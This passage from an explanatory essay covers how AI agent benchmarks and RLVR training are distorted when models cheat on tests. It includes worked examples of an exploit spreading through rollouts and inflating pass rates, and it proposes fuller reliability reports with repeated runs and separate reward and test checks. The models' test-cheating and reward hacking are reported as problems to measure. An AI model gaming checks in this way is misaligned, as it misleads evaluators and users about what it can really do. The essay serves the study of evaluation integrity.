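Suppose that in ten attempts a model succeeds honestly five times, fails honestly twice and cheats three times. Its score is 50% if cheats count as failures, 71% if the tester discards them and 80% if they count as successes. Counting them as failures is right for a user who wants the task done as instructed, but it may underestimate what the model could do honestly. Discarding them can overestimate its ability, because a model may cheat most on the tasks it can't solve. When METR discarded cheating attempts, it also lost all its data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three horizons a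 robust measurement. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

### When a faulty test supplies the reward

RLVR assigns rewards using the same kind of check as the hidden tests in coding benchmarks, so a flaw that distorts a score can also change what a model learns. Suppose eight rollouts all fix a bug, but only one happens to use the function name that the test requires. GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven other correct solutions −0.38. This trains the model to guess or remember names without improving its fixes.

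A test that can be cheated is more dangerous. Suppose 2% of rollouts exploit the test and always pass, while the others solve the task and pass 40% of the time. If training only filters for passes and nothing else changes, the exploit spreads to 67% of rollouts after five rounds. The measured pass rate rises from 41% to 80%, which a benchmark with the same flaw would show as a large improvement, but the share of rollouts that solve the task without the exploit falls from 39% to 13%.

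Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO, using the checks in their office benchmark as rewards, which raised its average success from 51.7% to 60.8%. Those checks are harder to game than many others because they inspect the whole outcome and penalize unwanted changes. But when training and testing use the same kind of check, the test results can't reveal a fault that the checks share. Developers need to score the trained model with tests written separately from those used as rewards.

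### What a fair reliability report would contain

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a detailed report for AI agents in finance. It would list success across repeated runs, consistency on equivalent requests, performance under controlled changes, rule-breaking and, where possible, the accuracy of the agent's stated confidence. It would also describe recurring failures, how serious they were and whether the agent recovered. The proposal keeps these results separate so that a developer can't offset a dangerous weakness with a good average, and sets minimum standards before testing so that a developer can't choose a threshold after seeing the results.

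For models that reason in writing, the report should add verified pass@N, so that lucky answers don't count, and causal importance, to show whether the answers depend on the reasoning. It should also include scores under each way of counting cheats and the results of an audit of the tests.

Small leads also need repeated testing. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash solved only five more of the 555 tasks than Claude Opus 5. The researchers therefore ran the whole benchmark twice more and reported each model's average, the spread between rounds and the share of tasks it solved all three times.

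How reliable a model must be depends on how people use it. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant if someone reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone and its failures are unpredictable. Showing very high reliability directly takes many trials. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than 1% of the time on a task, a tester needs 299 successes in a row.

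Developers already publish part of such a report. OpenAI releases benchmark results with each new model and has published both of its audits. But the figures above for success on every trial and for robustness to changed tools and wording come mostly from universities and from Microsoft, which tested other companies' models. Rabanser and colleagues find that agent benchmarks still typically report one accuracy figure from a single run.

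METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol came closer to a full report because OpenAI gave METR access to the raw chain of thought and information about internal incidents. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but warns against relying on the evaluation as formal oversight.
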